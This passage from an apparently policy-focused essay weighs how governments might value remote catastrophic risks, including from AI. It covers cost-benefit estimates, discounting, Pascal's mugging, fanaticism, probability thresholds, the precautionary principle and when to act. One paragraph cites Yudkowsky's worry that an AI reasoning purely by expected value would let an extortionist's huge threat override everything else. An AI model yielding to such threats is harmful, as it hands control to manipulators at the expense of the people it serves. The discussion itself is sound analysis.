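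The measures include prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control, and research on AI safety. Shulman and Thornley expect the whole package to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Their cautious calculation runs as follows:

1. A cut of 0.1 percentage points, multiplied by five-ninths and by 330 million Americans, prevents about 181,500 expected American deaths.
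2. At $7 million each, the lowest figure that the US Department of Transportation uses, this is worth $1.27 trillion.
3. If the benefit comes only after ten years, discounting at 7 per cent a year reduces it to $646 billion.

The benefits are more than one and a half times the cost. About 80 per cent of the years of life saved would go to people already alive, and their share alone is worth about $517 billion. Under assumptions that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, including a reduction in risk of 0.5 percentage points, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

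On the cautious assumptions, the package breaks even if it cuts the risk by 0.062 percentage points, about a thirtieth of a risk of 1.85 per cent. If the total risk were only 0.1 per cent a decade, the package would have to remove 62 per cent of it to break even. Someone who thinks Ord's estimates are far too high can therefore accept every other step and still reject the conclusion.

The case for the pandemic measures is stronger because it doesn't have to rely on the risk of extinction. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance of one from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than Shulman and Thornley expect the pandemic measures to cost. No similar argument supports the AI research, which accounts for at most $10 billion of the package.

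### The risk that faster growth would justify

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask how much extinction risk an ideal planner would accept in return for very rapid growth. They imagine AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people and that takes over the most important decisions. If its goals suit humanity, the economy might grow by 30 per cent a year instead of 1.75 per cent. If they do not, everyone dies, either at once or later.

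Their answer depends almost entirely on risk aversion, which here means how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The table shows the highest chance of immediate extinction the planner would accept at a discount rate of 3 per cent.

| Coefficient of risk aversion | Highest acceptable chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

At a coefficient of 1, wealth can raise welfare without limit, so enormous riches can make up for a large chance of death. Above 1, welfare has a ceiling, and people already fairly close to it have little to gain from more wealth and much to lose by dying. Growiec and Prettner prefer 1.5, which is in line with most studies of individuals, but they warn that nobody knows whether such findings apply to how much risk of extinction humanity should accept.

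They also calculated how much consumption the planner would give up to remove the risk completely, using a coefficient of 1 to keep the figures low. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of immediate extinction and, otherwise, a 1 per cent chance of extinction after 50 years. The planner would give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year, forever, and about 25 per cent if the economy grew by 30 per cent a year and the discount rate was 3 per cent. The 25 per cent is less of a sacrifice than it sounds, because an economy growing that fast would make it up in about a year.

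Growiec and Prettner conclude that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal", because actual spending is close to zero per cent of world consumption. That does not follow from willingness to pay alone. A person might give half their income for a cure that is sure to work and still be right to spend nothing on treatments that do not work. The 10 per cent figure also applies to a world in which AI has already taken over. Growiec and Prettner link it to Yann LeCun's very low estimate, but in their illustration of his view the chance that AI arrives and takes over is 0.5 per cent, and the overall chance of extinction is 0.01 per cent.

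### Discounting and future generations

Discounting reduces the value of costs and benefits that come later. At a rate of *r* a year, a benefit in year *t* is worth its full value divided by (1 + *r*)^*t*. The standard British rate, set out in HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), is 3.5 per cent for the first 30 years. It consists of 0.5 per cent for impatience, 1 per cent for "catastrophic risk" and 2 per cent because people will probably be richer and value an extra pound less. The rate for life and health is 1.5 per cent, which leaves out the 2 per cent because an extra year of life does not lose value as people get richer.

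Both discount rates fall after 30 years and again after 75. At these rates, £100 of ordinary benefits a century from now counts as about £5 today, while 100 lives saved then count as about 28 saved today.

Freeman and Groom's *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026), an independent review commissioned by the Treasury, found that the 1 per cent for catastrophic risk combines existential risk, individual mortality and the risk of a project becoming obsolete, with no breakdown of how much each contributes. The figure is therefore not an estimate of the chance of extinction, which at 1 per cent a year would be nearly 10 per cent over a decade and 63 per cent over a century. Freeman and Groom recommended a standard discount rate of 3 per cent, and 1.5 per cent for projects such as pandemic preparedness that help most when society is worst off. They thought neither rate well suited to extinction,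 because it is irreversible, and preferred methods that put a value on keeping choices open.

Over ten years, the choice of rate changes the value of a programme only modestly. It matters far more once future generations count. A benefit that continues at the same level every year forever is worth 1/*r* times its yearly value:

- at 3.5 per cent, about 29 years' worth
- at 1.5 per cent, about 67 years' worth
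- at 0.1 per cent, 1,000 years' worth
- at zero, an unlimited amount.

*Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) starts with a rate of zero, on the grounds that a person's welfare should count equally whenever they live, and then tests other rates. Under the Treasury's approach, officials repeat the calculation without the 0.5 per cent for impatience for proposals that look more than 50 years ahead, and report the difference. Freeman and Groom would drop this test and show ministers the undiscounted benefits for each period, so that ministers could discuss fairness between generations openly.

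Giving the future some weight does not have to produce an enormous figure. Jones added a future population the same size as the present one and valued each new life at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old. This tripled the value at stake and raised his baseline answer from 15.8 to 29.5 per cent of GDP. The same apparent mistake affects both percentages, but not the tripling.

Some philosophers go much further and argue that the loss of all future generations would outweigh almost anything that could happen to people now. Shulman and Thornley think a democratic government cannot act on this view, because it would justify cutting pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in the risk, and voters would soon remove a government that tried. They recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead, and expect it to achieve almost as much. Governments could also fund projects that mainly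 help later generations, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild, when the public is willing to pay for them.

### Thorstad's objection

Even without discounting, the future may be worth less than it seems, because humanity has to survive each century to reach the next. The philosopher David Thorstad developed this point in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). In his simplest model, every century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then:

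(1 − *r*)*v* + (1 − *r*)²*v* + (1 − *r*)³*v* + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

If the risk is 20 per cent a century, the future is worth 4*v*, or four times the value of one century. Cutting the present century's risk by a tenth, to 18 per cent, raises that to 4.1*v*. If the risk is only 1 per cent a century, the future is worth 99*v*, and cutting the present century's risk by a tenth raises that to 99.1*v*. The gain is 0.1*v* in both cases. When the risk is higher, cutting it by a tenth is more likely to prevent extinction, but humanity would probably die out soon afterwards anyway, and the two effects cancel exactly. In this model, even removing all of this century's risk is worth no more than *v*.

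People who think the risk is high often conclude that reducing it is astronomically valuable, but Thorstad's model shows that they also need to believe the risk will later fall to a low level. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent this century and 0.1 per cent in every later one. The future is then worth 800*v*, and cutting this century's risk by a tenth adds 20*v*, which is 200 times the earlier gain. Ord and others expect a fall of this kind, perhaps because people will learn to control dangerous technologies or settle other planets. Thorstad doubts that anyone has shown that the risk will fall that far and stay that low for so long.

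His objection does little to weaken the calculations that count only people now alive. And a gain of 0.1*v* is still large, since it equals ten years of everything that makes life worthwhile for all of humanity.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

All the calculations so far put a finite value on the loss. The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that this might be a mistake. His "dismal theorem" concerns how much people should give up today to have a little more in the future when they cannot rule out a complete collapse.

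An extra pound is worth more to a poorer person. With a risk aversion of 2, halving a person's consumption makes an extra pound four times as valuable to them. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that consumption will halve, and that each further halving is a third as likely as the one before. The first possibility adds 0.01 × 4, or 0.04, to the expected value of a future pound. The next is a third as likely but makes the pound four times as valuable again, so it adds about 0.053, and the one after that adds about 0.071. Each contribution is larger than the last, so the total grows without limit. People should then give up almost everything they have today to be sure of one more pound in the future.

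The total stays finite if the probabilities shrink by more than a factor of four at each step. Weitzman argued that they may not shrink that fast, because people have to judge how likely extreme outcomes are from a short record of milder ones. The resulting uncertainty produces a "fat tail", in which the probabilities of worse and worse outcomes shrink slowly.

The economist William Nordhaus gave the main reply in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011). The theorem holds only if an extra pound becomes infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero, which makes total collapse infinitely bad. People do not behave as if that were true. When they drive to work or take a slightly risky job, they accept a small chance of death for a modest gain. Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from such choices. If people set a finite price on a small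 risk of their own death, the expected loss from a small risk of everyone's death is finite too, at least when only people now alive count.

Weitzman accepted that the loss must have some limit but thought the answer would depend heavily on where economists set it. In the example, if consumption cannot fall below about a thousandth of its present level, the disasters add about 2 to the expected value of a future pound, on a scale where a pound today is worth 1. If the limit is a millionth, they add about 38. The theorem therefore gives good reason to distrust a precise figure for the value of preventing a catastrophe, but it does not justify unlimited spending. Whether a tiny chance of a vast but finite loss should dominate a decision is a separate question, which philosophers debate under the name "fanaticism".

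### How far spending reduces the risk

The least certain number in these calculations is how much risk a given sum of money removes. Jones assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove 50 per cent of the risk, and he ended a talk on his model in July 2025 by asking what evidence there was that such spending works. Shulman and Thornley defend their figure by appealing to intuition. They ask the reader to imagine 1,000 versions of the world that fit the evidence we have, and to agree that their package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one, which may well be true.

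The two assumptions differ by more than a factor of ten. The $400 billion package would cost about 1.4 per cent of a year's American GDP. With Jones's baseline effectiveness, it would remove about 0.5 per cent of the total risk. Shulman and Thornley put that risk at 1.85 per cent a decade, so the cut would be about 0.009 percentage points, whereas they assume at least 0.1. Using Jones's figure would reduce the value of the package from $646 billion to about $59 billion, and it would fail the cost-benefit test that it now passes comfortably.

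Some spending could increase the risk. Research on dangerous pathogens may help produce vaccines, but the pathogens sometimes escape from laboratories. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that experts disagree about the effects of the nuclear measures they list. Methods that make AI systems more reliable may encourage companies to deploy more powerful ones sooner.

Evidence is easier to get for some hazards than for others. Epidemiologists can test a detection system or a vaccine in ordinary outbreaks, and astronomers can count the asteroids that a new telescope finds. AI researchers can measure whether a safety method makes a model misbehave less often in tests, but nobody knows how to convert that result into a change in the probability of extinction.

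A government can still work out how effective a programme would have to be to justify its cost, and ask specialists whether that is plausible. If the risk of extinction over ten years is 0.1 per cent, a £100 million programme is worth its cost to the UK if it removes about 1/1,400 of that risk. If the risk is one in a million, the same programme would have to remove nearly three-quarters of it.

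## Asking whether the probability is too small to count

If only the size of a loss multiplied by its probability matters, a large enough imagined loss can justify any budget, however unlikely it is. Suppose somebody warns a government of a danger with a one in a trillion chance of killing everyone. Among the 8 billion people now alive, the expected loss is 0.008 deaths, worth about £16,000 at the British rate of £2 million per death avoided. The person then adds that humanity might otherwise survive for a billion years, with 10 billion people born every century. Counting those 10^17 future lives raises the expected loss to 100,000 lives, or £200 billion. Assuming a future population a thousand times larger raises it to £200 trillion, more than twice what the world produces in a year, even though the person has offered no new evidence that the danger exists.

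### Pascal's mugging

The AI researcher Yudkowsky (2007) named this problem in *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people if you refuse. The arrows mean repeated powers. Even 3^^^3, a far smaller number, is a tower of threes (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) more than 7 trillion layers tall. The name alludes to Pascal's wager, the argument that any chance of eternal happiness outweighs every earthly loss. But the mugger's threat is finite, so nobody can dismiss it as a puzzle about infinity.

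An obvious reply is that the threat becomes less believable as the number of victims grows, but Yudkowsky doubted that this happens fast enough to offset the extra deaths. The best-known formal methods for judging plausibility penalise a hypothesis for the length of its shortest description, and "3^^^^3" is a very short way to write an enormous number. The number of deaths can therefore grow much faster than the probability shrinks. Yudkowsky worried that an AI built to calculate in this way would let such threats override everything else, and he had no satisfactory solution.

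In the version by Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal’s mugging*, the mugger has forgotten his gun and offers Pascal a deal instead. Pascal's wallet contains 10 livres, which are worth one happy day to him. He thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep any promise, so the mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life:

1,000 quadrillion days × 1/(10 quadrillion) = 100 days

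Pascal can find no mistake in the arithmetic and hands over the wallet, for an expected gain of 99 days.

He might have objected that a magician could just as well punish people who pay. The two possibilities would then cancel out, just as the chance that dropping a pencil would destroy the world cancels out with the chance that holding on to it would. This is a good reason to ignore a story with no evidence behind it. But with stakes this large, even a tiny difference between the two probabilities would determine whether he should pay.

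### A chain of gambles

Any general rule that allows refusing to pay has awkward consequences, even though refusing seems like common sense. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that multiplies the years by 10 and the probability of getting them by 0.999, then repeats the offer on the same terms.

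| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 693 | 10^693 | about 50% |
| 6,904 | 10^6,904 | about 0.1% |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | below one in 10^21 |

Each trade looks excellent, yet someone who accepts them all will almost certainly die that night. There are only three ways to respond.

The first is to accept the whole chain. Beckstead and Thomas call this reckless, and it is nearly the same as what other philosophers call fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of a large enough gain or loss outweighs any certain moderate one. Recklessness causes problems in the St Petersburg gamble, which offers a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on forever. Each possibility adds one unit to the expected value, so the total is infinite and the gamble seems better than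 any prize it can give. A reckless person would therefore give up any prize they had just won to play again. Recklessness also implies that any chance of an infinite reward, however small, is better than a guaranteed finite reward of any size.

The second response is to refuse at some point, which Beckstead and Thomas call timid. At that point, no increase in the reward, however large, can make up for a tiny drop in its probability. They illustrate this with a raffle that has a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives. An improved raffle saves 10,000 lives if the ticket wins, except that one win in every 100 goes wrong and saves only 999. The next version saves 100,000, or 998 when a win goes wrong. Each change makes a win almost certain to save ten times as many people, and at worst saves one fewer person. After 1,000 changes, a win that goes wrong saves nobody, so the raffle offers a 9.9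 per cent chance of saving a vast number of people. A timid person has to reject some chain of changes like this, though no single change seems worth rejecting.

The third response is that each ticket is better than the one before it, but the last is not better than the first. Someone with these preferences would make all 50,000 trades and then pay to swap the last ticket for the original, and the devil could then offer the same trades again.

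The same choice arises for losses. Being timid about them means that, beyond some point, avoiding even a vastly greater loss cannot justify accepting a slightly larger chance of a smaller one. Beckstead and Thomas find this even less plausible than timidity about gains. An extra year of misery seems no less bad when many people are already miserable, so the usual explanation for timidity, that extra amounts of a good thing matter less and less, does not seem to carry over to losses.

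### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues that the reckless response is the best of the three. In one example, a donor can spend $2,000 either to prevent one death from malaria for certain or to fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has a tiny chance, perhaps one in 10^100, of allowing infinitely many blissful lives, and multiplying value by probability still favours it. Wilkinson extends the principle to finite rewards, arguing that for any probability above zero, some finite reward is large enough to make the gamble better than a modest certain gain.

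Wilkinson admits that this sounds absurd, but replies that people have poor instincts about small probabilities. In one study, mock jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. In another, many respondents thought an operation with a 1 per cent chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. These studies make the instinct against long shots less trustworthy, but they aren't a reason to take long shots.

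The positive argument for fanaticism draws on the consequences of rejecting it. One way to reject it is to put a ceiling on how good the world can be. The value of a new benefit then depends on how close the world already is to the ceiling, and therefore on everyone who has ever lived. An official choosing between two health programmes might have to find out how happy the ancient Egyptians were, although neither programme can affect them. Someone who rejects fanaticism may also refuse to rank one gamble above another, even though they already know that they would if they learned more.

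Other philosophers doubt that these problems settle the matter. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, defends a moderate theory and argues that fanatics face some of the same problems. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, takes an intermediate position: reasonable people may have a range of attitudes to extreme risks, but not the most sweeping forms of either view. A government that refuses to act on a one-in-a-trillion scenario is therefore not making an elementary mistake, but it can't claim that decision theory requires it to refuse.

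### Ignoring everything below a threshold

The simplest way to dismiss a remote chance of catastrophe is to treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714. Monton (2019) defends it in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, arguing that people who always maximise expected value will sometimes end up poor and close to death for no good reason.

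People who would ignore very small probabilities have proposed very different thresholds. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. Monton has suggested one in 2 quadrillion, which is 200 billion times smaller. A government using Buffon's threshold would ignore the 1 in 120,000 chance of a large asteroid impact this century. Monton's threshold would let it ignore Bostrom's mugger, but it would still have to consider almost every danger that scientists have raised with ministers.

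Any threshold also depends on how people divide up the possibilities. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, describes a game that picks a whole number from −1 to 9,998 at random and pays that many dollars. The average prize is about $5,000 and the worst result is losing a dollar, so anyone should want to play. Yet each number has only a one in 10,000 chance, so a person who ignores chances below one in 1,000 would ignore every possible result.

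Dividing the risk of a catastrophe into small parts can also make it seem negligible. Suppose a committee ignores any probability below one in 10,000 and hears that the chance of a catastrophe from AI is 1 per cent. If an adviser divides this into 1,000 separate scenarios, each with a chance of one in 100,000, the committee can dismiss them one by one. It can also dismiss a yearly chance of one in 20,000 every year, even though this adds up to about 0.5 per cent over a century.

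Beckstead and Thomas describe a better rule, called tail discounting. An assessor ranks all possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores those at each end, up to a fixed total probability. The 1,000 scenarios then count together, because they all lie at the bad end and their combined chance is 1 per cent. But a committee that applied this rule one year at a time would still ignore the risk every year.

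Tail discounting also treats probabilities just above and just below its threshold very differently. If the threshold is one in a million, a slightly smaller chance of saving 10^80 lives is no better than a slightly larger chance of saving one life. Estimates of remote risks are often wrong by a factor of ten or more, so a small revision could move a danger from no weight to enormous weight.

Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* gives a different reason to ignore tiny probabilities, which is that we often lack the evidence to distinguish them from zero. This seems to suit public decisions better than a fixed cut-off. Astronomers can defend their estimate of the asteroid risk, whereas Pascal had no way to tell whether the chance of the mugger keeping his word was one in 10 quadrillion or a billion times smaller. A government can therefore ask how someone arrived at a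 small probability before deciding whether to act on it. The drawback is that there may be little evidence of an unprecedented danger until it is close.

### Risks that regulators already limit

None of this gives a government a reason to ignore a risk of 0.1 to 5 per cent. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Pascal's mugging* points out that people sometimes apply the term to any case with high stakes, although a mugging also needs a very small probability. The UK's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates safety at work, sets limits for much smaller risks. Its 2001 guidance *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as intolerable for most workers, and above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for members of the public who live with a hazard for the wider benefit of society. It calls risks below 1 in a million a year "broadly acceptable". Between these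 levels, whoever creates the risk must reduce it until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

An extinction event would kill everyone, so each person's yearly risk of dying in one equals its hazard rate. If that rate is constant over the decade, the limits for the public would apply as follows.

| Chance of extinction over ten years | Yearly risk to each person | Category for the public |
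|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 1 in 195 | intolerable |
| 1% | about 1 in 1,000 | intolerable |
| 0.1% | about 1 in 10,000 | at the limit |
| 0.01% | about 1 in 100,000 | tolerable if reduced as far as is reasonable |
| one in a million | about 1 in 10 million | broadly acceptable |

All five rows count as a "remote chance", but a regulator would close a chemical plant that exposed its neighbours to the risk in the first row.

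These limits are for one person's risk from a single activity, and the Executive is more concerned about accidents that kill many people at once. It suggests that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people should be considered intolerable if its chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. That is about 0.2 per cent over a decade, and extinction would kill perhaps 160 million times as many people.

The Executive designed these limits for identifiable employers and sites, and it has no power to apply them to AI developers around the world. The limits show how large a risk the British state is normally willing to impose on people, but not whether a particular measure would reduce the risk from AI. Employers must still take any cheap and effective precautions against a "broadly acceptable" risk, so the Executive does not treat such a risk as zero.

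People also take precautions against very small risks in private life. Someone who puts on a seat belt for one short journey is guarding against a remote chance of death, and nobody thinks this is fanatical. But wearing a seat belt takes almost no effort. As *Some thoughts on fanaticism* argues, it doesn't follow that people should make any sacrifice, however large, for a one in a million chance of a very large reward.

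### Tiny changes and enormous futures

The problem returns when a project changes the risk only slightly. Suppose a project costs £1 million and lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion. It prevents 8 expected deaths among people now alive, a benefit worth £16 million. If the calculation also includes 10^17 future lives, the project prevents 100 million expected deaths and is worth £200 trillion, which would give it priority over every hospital in the country.

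Tarsney explains why a threshold does not remove this difficulty. In real decisions, the catastrophe itself is usually more likely than one in a billion. The project might lower its probability by one in a billion, from 1 per cent to 0.9999999 per cent. Both figures are far above any sensible threshold, so a rule that ignores only improbable outcomes gives the change its full weight.

The government could instead ignore small *changes* in probability, but these can add up. If it repeatedly accepted minor benefits that each raised the chance of extinction by one in a million, extinction would be certain after a million such choices. Tarsney shows that, given some very weak assumptions, any general rule of this kind leads to circular preferences.

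In *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, the philosopher Petra Kosonen argues that the case for protecting the far future remains largely intact even if we ignore small probabilities. The chance of extinction over the next century seems too high to ignore. One objection is that no single contributor is likely to make the difference between survival and extinction. Kosonen replies that contributors have to consider what they can achieve together. A million projects that each lower the risk by one in a billion would lower it by 0.1 percentage points. If every funder dismissed its own share as negligible, none would act. Voters face a similar choice, since one vote rarely decides an election.

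This is a good answer when the small contributions add up, as when each telescope searches another part of the sky for asteroids. It does not help a project whose "one in a billion" is a guess. For most government spending, officials can estimate the effect of a whole programme instead of assigning a probability to each research grant.

Appeals to large numbers of future lives could support almost any action, even when every step of the argument is fairly realistic. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. His argument relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday action might affect it, so he needs no magic powers. The same reasoning could also support refusing to buy the drink.

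A practical test is to leave out future lives and see whether the measure is still worth its cost. If it is, as the spending models suggest for some measures, the government does not have to take a position on fanaticism. If the measure is worth its cost only when 10^17 future people are counted, ministers should know that the case for it depends on a disputed philosophical view as well as on an estimate of the risk.

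### The precautionary principle

The main alternative to multiplying losses by probabilities is the precautionary principle. Its best-known version is in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment. Under that version, if there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) traces how courts and treaties have given the principle several meanings.

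The weakest reading of the precautionary principle permits a government to act before the science is settled. The World Trade Organization's appeal body took a similar view in a case about asbestos, holding that a state may rely on a respected minority of scientists. A stronger reading creates a duty to take precautions. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that states sponsoring work on the deep seabed have this duty where there are "plausible indications of potential risks". The strongest reading requires the developer of a hazardous technology to prove that it is safe. The UN's World Charter for Nature of 1982 adopts something like this, but in 2010 the International Court of Justice declined to reverse the burden of proof in a dispute over pulp mills.

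The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known criticism in *Laws of Fear* (2005), arguing that a strong precautionary principle is paralysing because it forbids both regulation and inaction. For example, a country that bans nuclear power to avoid an accident may burn more coal, which also kills people, so the principle gives clear guidance only if the country ignores one of the two dangers.

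According to Druzin and colleagues, Sunstein still supported precaution against potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities, and proposed an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for them. In such cases he thought that a large margin of safety made sense and that regulators needed less evidence than usual, though they should choose the cheapest measures that achieve their aim. The principle sets no size for this margin. It suits AI better than asteroids, because astronomers can estimate the probability of an asteroid impact.

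Druzin and colleagues go further and argue that states already have a legal obligation to regulate AI because of the risk of extinction. In their view, precaution has become a general principle of international law, extending beyond the environment to public health and dangerous technologies. They combine this principle with the right to life, which human rights treaties require states to protect. They conclude that scientific disagreement cannot excuse inaction, because many experts consider the threat serious and extinction would be irreversible.

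The first step is the most doubtful. A World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively ruled that precaution was a general principle of law, and some scholars still confine it to the environment. In *Tătar v. Romania*, the European Court of Human Rights did rely partly on precaution when it ruled against Romania for failing to assess industrial risks seriously and inform the public. A court that followed this example might require a government to investigate the danger from AI, which is close to what the Lords committee wanted, but it would have much less basis for ordering a limit on the size of AI models.

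The precautionary principle also needs a way to exclude threats like the one made by Yudkowsky's stranger, who threatens irreversible harm on an enormous scale and whom nobody can be completely certain is lying. The seabed chamber's requirement of "plausible indications" would exclude his threat. That requirement is in effect a threshold for evidence, and officials still have to decide what counts as plausible.

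### Choosing without a probability

Economists and philosophers have also proposed rules for decisions in which the probabilities are unknown. The simplest, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. A government that followed it could reject useful precautions, such as the earlier programme that costs £1 billion and removes a tenth of the risk of a £100 trillion loss. The worst outcome without the programme is the loss, and the worst outcome with it is the same loss plus the £1 billion, so the government would not spend the money. It would, however, spend £50 trillion to remove the risk completely, even if the chance of the loss were one in a trillion.

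People who are averse to ambiguity prefer known odds to unknown ones. Many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour wins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) treats such imprecise probabilities as one of four major challenges to the standard theory of rational choice. One rule is to accept a range of probabilities, calculate each option's expected value at the point in the range that is worst for that option, and choose the option with the highest result.

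Suppose that experts put the chance of the £100 trillion loss between 0.001 and 5 per cent. At the bottom of the range, the programme saves an expected £100 million, a tenth of its cost. At the top, it saves an expected £500 billion. Both options have their worst expected outcomes at 5 per cent, so the rule uses that figure and recommends the programme. Unlike maximin, the rule takes account of a reduction in the risk even if the programme doesn't eliminate it.

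The result depends heavily on which estimates the government includes. A single witness's estimate of 50 per cent raises the programme's apparent benefit to £5 trillion, even if 99 others say 0.001 per cent. The rule also gives no protection against a mugger, because he can get his way by threatening a larger loss whenever the range extends above zero.

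## Deciding when to start

A government that decides a remote risk is worth reducing still has to choose when to begin. Many protective measures take years to work, so a government that waits until the danger is close will have only the quick ones left. A minister could easily make this mistake with AI by putting off action until the 2030s, because the Lords committee thought it highly likely that AI would cause no existential catastrophe before February 2034.

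### Lead times

The lead time of a measure is the time between deciding on it and having it work. It determines how long a government can safely wait:

latest safe start = earliest plausible date of the catastrophe − lead time

The European Union's AI Act shows how long legislation can take. Ursula von der Leyen promised a law on AI in July 2019, shortly before she became President of the European Commission. The Commission proposed one in April 2021, it entered into force in August 2024, and its first bans applied from February 2025. The Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026, seven years after the promise, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a think tank's commentary on a scientific report of the same name. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing some of the rules for high-risk systems until at least 2027. Starting early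 did let legislators add rules for general-purpose models before they passed the law, since ChatGPT appeared a year and a half after the proposal.

A measure can take even longer when the technology exists but the public isn't ready to accept it. Volvo introduced the modern three-point seat belt in 1959, and by the late 1960s British law required new cars to have belts in the front. Drivers did not have to wear them until January 1983, after several bills had failed in Parliament, and adults in the back did not have to until 1991.

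Suppose a law on AI has to be working by February 2034. If it takes seven years, as the EU's did, the government must start by February 2027. If it takes 15 years, roughly the time between cars being fitted with front seat belts and people having to wear them, the government should have started by February 2019, five years before the committee reported.

The "earliest plausible date" depends on how large a chance of being too late a government will accept. For the hypothetical risk described earlier, which doubles every decade, the cumulative probability is 0.1 per cent after ten years and 1.5 per cent after 40. If a measure takes seven years to complete, a government that will accept only a 0.1 per cent chance of being too late has three years to begin it, while one that will accept 1.5 per cent has 33 years.

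A measure begun after the latest safe start can still help, but each further year of delay reduces its benefit. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe, spread evenly over the second decade from now, and a measure that takes seven years to put in place would then halve the risk. A government can start at any point in the first three years and get the full benefit. After that, each year of delay adds 0.05 percentage points to the total risk. If the catastrophe would cost £10,000 billion, each of those years adds £5 billion to the expected loss.

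### The value of waiting

Waiting can also be valuable. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed that someone facing a choice they cannot undo should count its option value, which is the value of keeping the choice open until they know more.

Suppose a government can flood a valley to build a dam worth £100 million. The unspoilt valley is equally likely to be worth £20 million or £160 million, and ecologists will know which in five years. Its average value is £90 million, so the dam is the better choice if the government must decide today. But if the government waits, it can build the dam if the valley proves to be worth less and keep the valley if it proves to be worth more. The average result is then (100 + 160) ÷ 2, or £130 million. The £30 million gain from being able to wait is called the option value, and the government should wait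 if the five-year delay would cost less than that.

The argument depends on two conditions. First, only one of the choices is permanent, because the government can turn the valley into a reservoir later but can't turn the reservoir back into the valley. Second, the ecologists must learn something about the valley's worth that could change the decision, since otherwise waiting would gain nothing.

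With an existential risk, option value, the benefit of keeping choices open, can favour either waiting or acting early. Money spent on a specialised laboratory cannot be recovered if the danger turns out to be imaginary, which is a reason to wait if better knowledge is coming. But nobody can undo an extinction, while a surviving society can still change its mind about the precautions, and this is a reason to act early. Precautions that are easy to reverse, such as a rule with an expiry date, weaken the case for waiting.

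### Acting before the evidence is in

David Collingridge described a related difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a society can change its course easily but can't foresee which changes it will need. By the time the harm is obvious, the technology is so widespread that changing it is slow and expensive. A city council in 1900 could have planned its streets to limit the number of cars, but it had no reason to expect traffic jams. By the time later councils faced traffic jams, many people lived in suburbs they could reach only by car. Collingridge recommended making choices that are easy to correct and actively searching for mistakes.

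In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Yoshua Bengio and more than 100 other experts describe an "evidence dilemma" for AI. Capabilities improve quickly, but researchers need time to collect and assess evidence about the risks. Policymakers who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed, while those who act too early may entrench measures that do not work or even do harm. Bad rules can therefore become entrenched, as well as the technology that mainly worried Collingridge.

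Several AI companies faced such a decision in 2025. They released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, although they had not shown that the models were dangerous. A company can remove a safeguard if later tests are reassuring, but it cannot recall a model it has published for anyone to download.

A government can also try to get the evidence sooner. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for policymakers to set up better reporting by leading AI developers, which would help scientists study the risks. This step costs little compared with restricting the technology and is easy to reverse.

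The evidence may still come too late. In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 Forethought essay, Toby Ord argues that we are unlikely to know when AI will transform the world until the transformation is already happening. Governments would then have time only for the crudest responses. He also warns ministers against choosing whichever credible date suits them. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year can't plan as if it won't, even though experts think it probably won't.

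### Acting now or waiting for a warning

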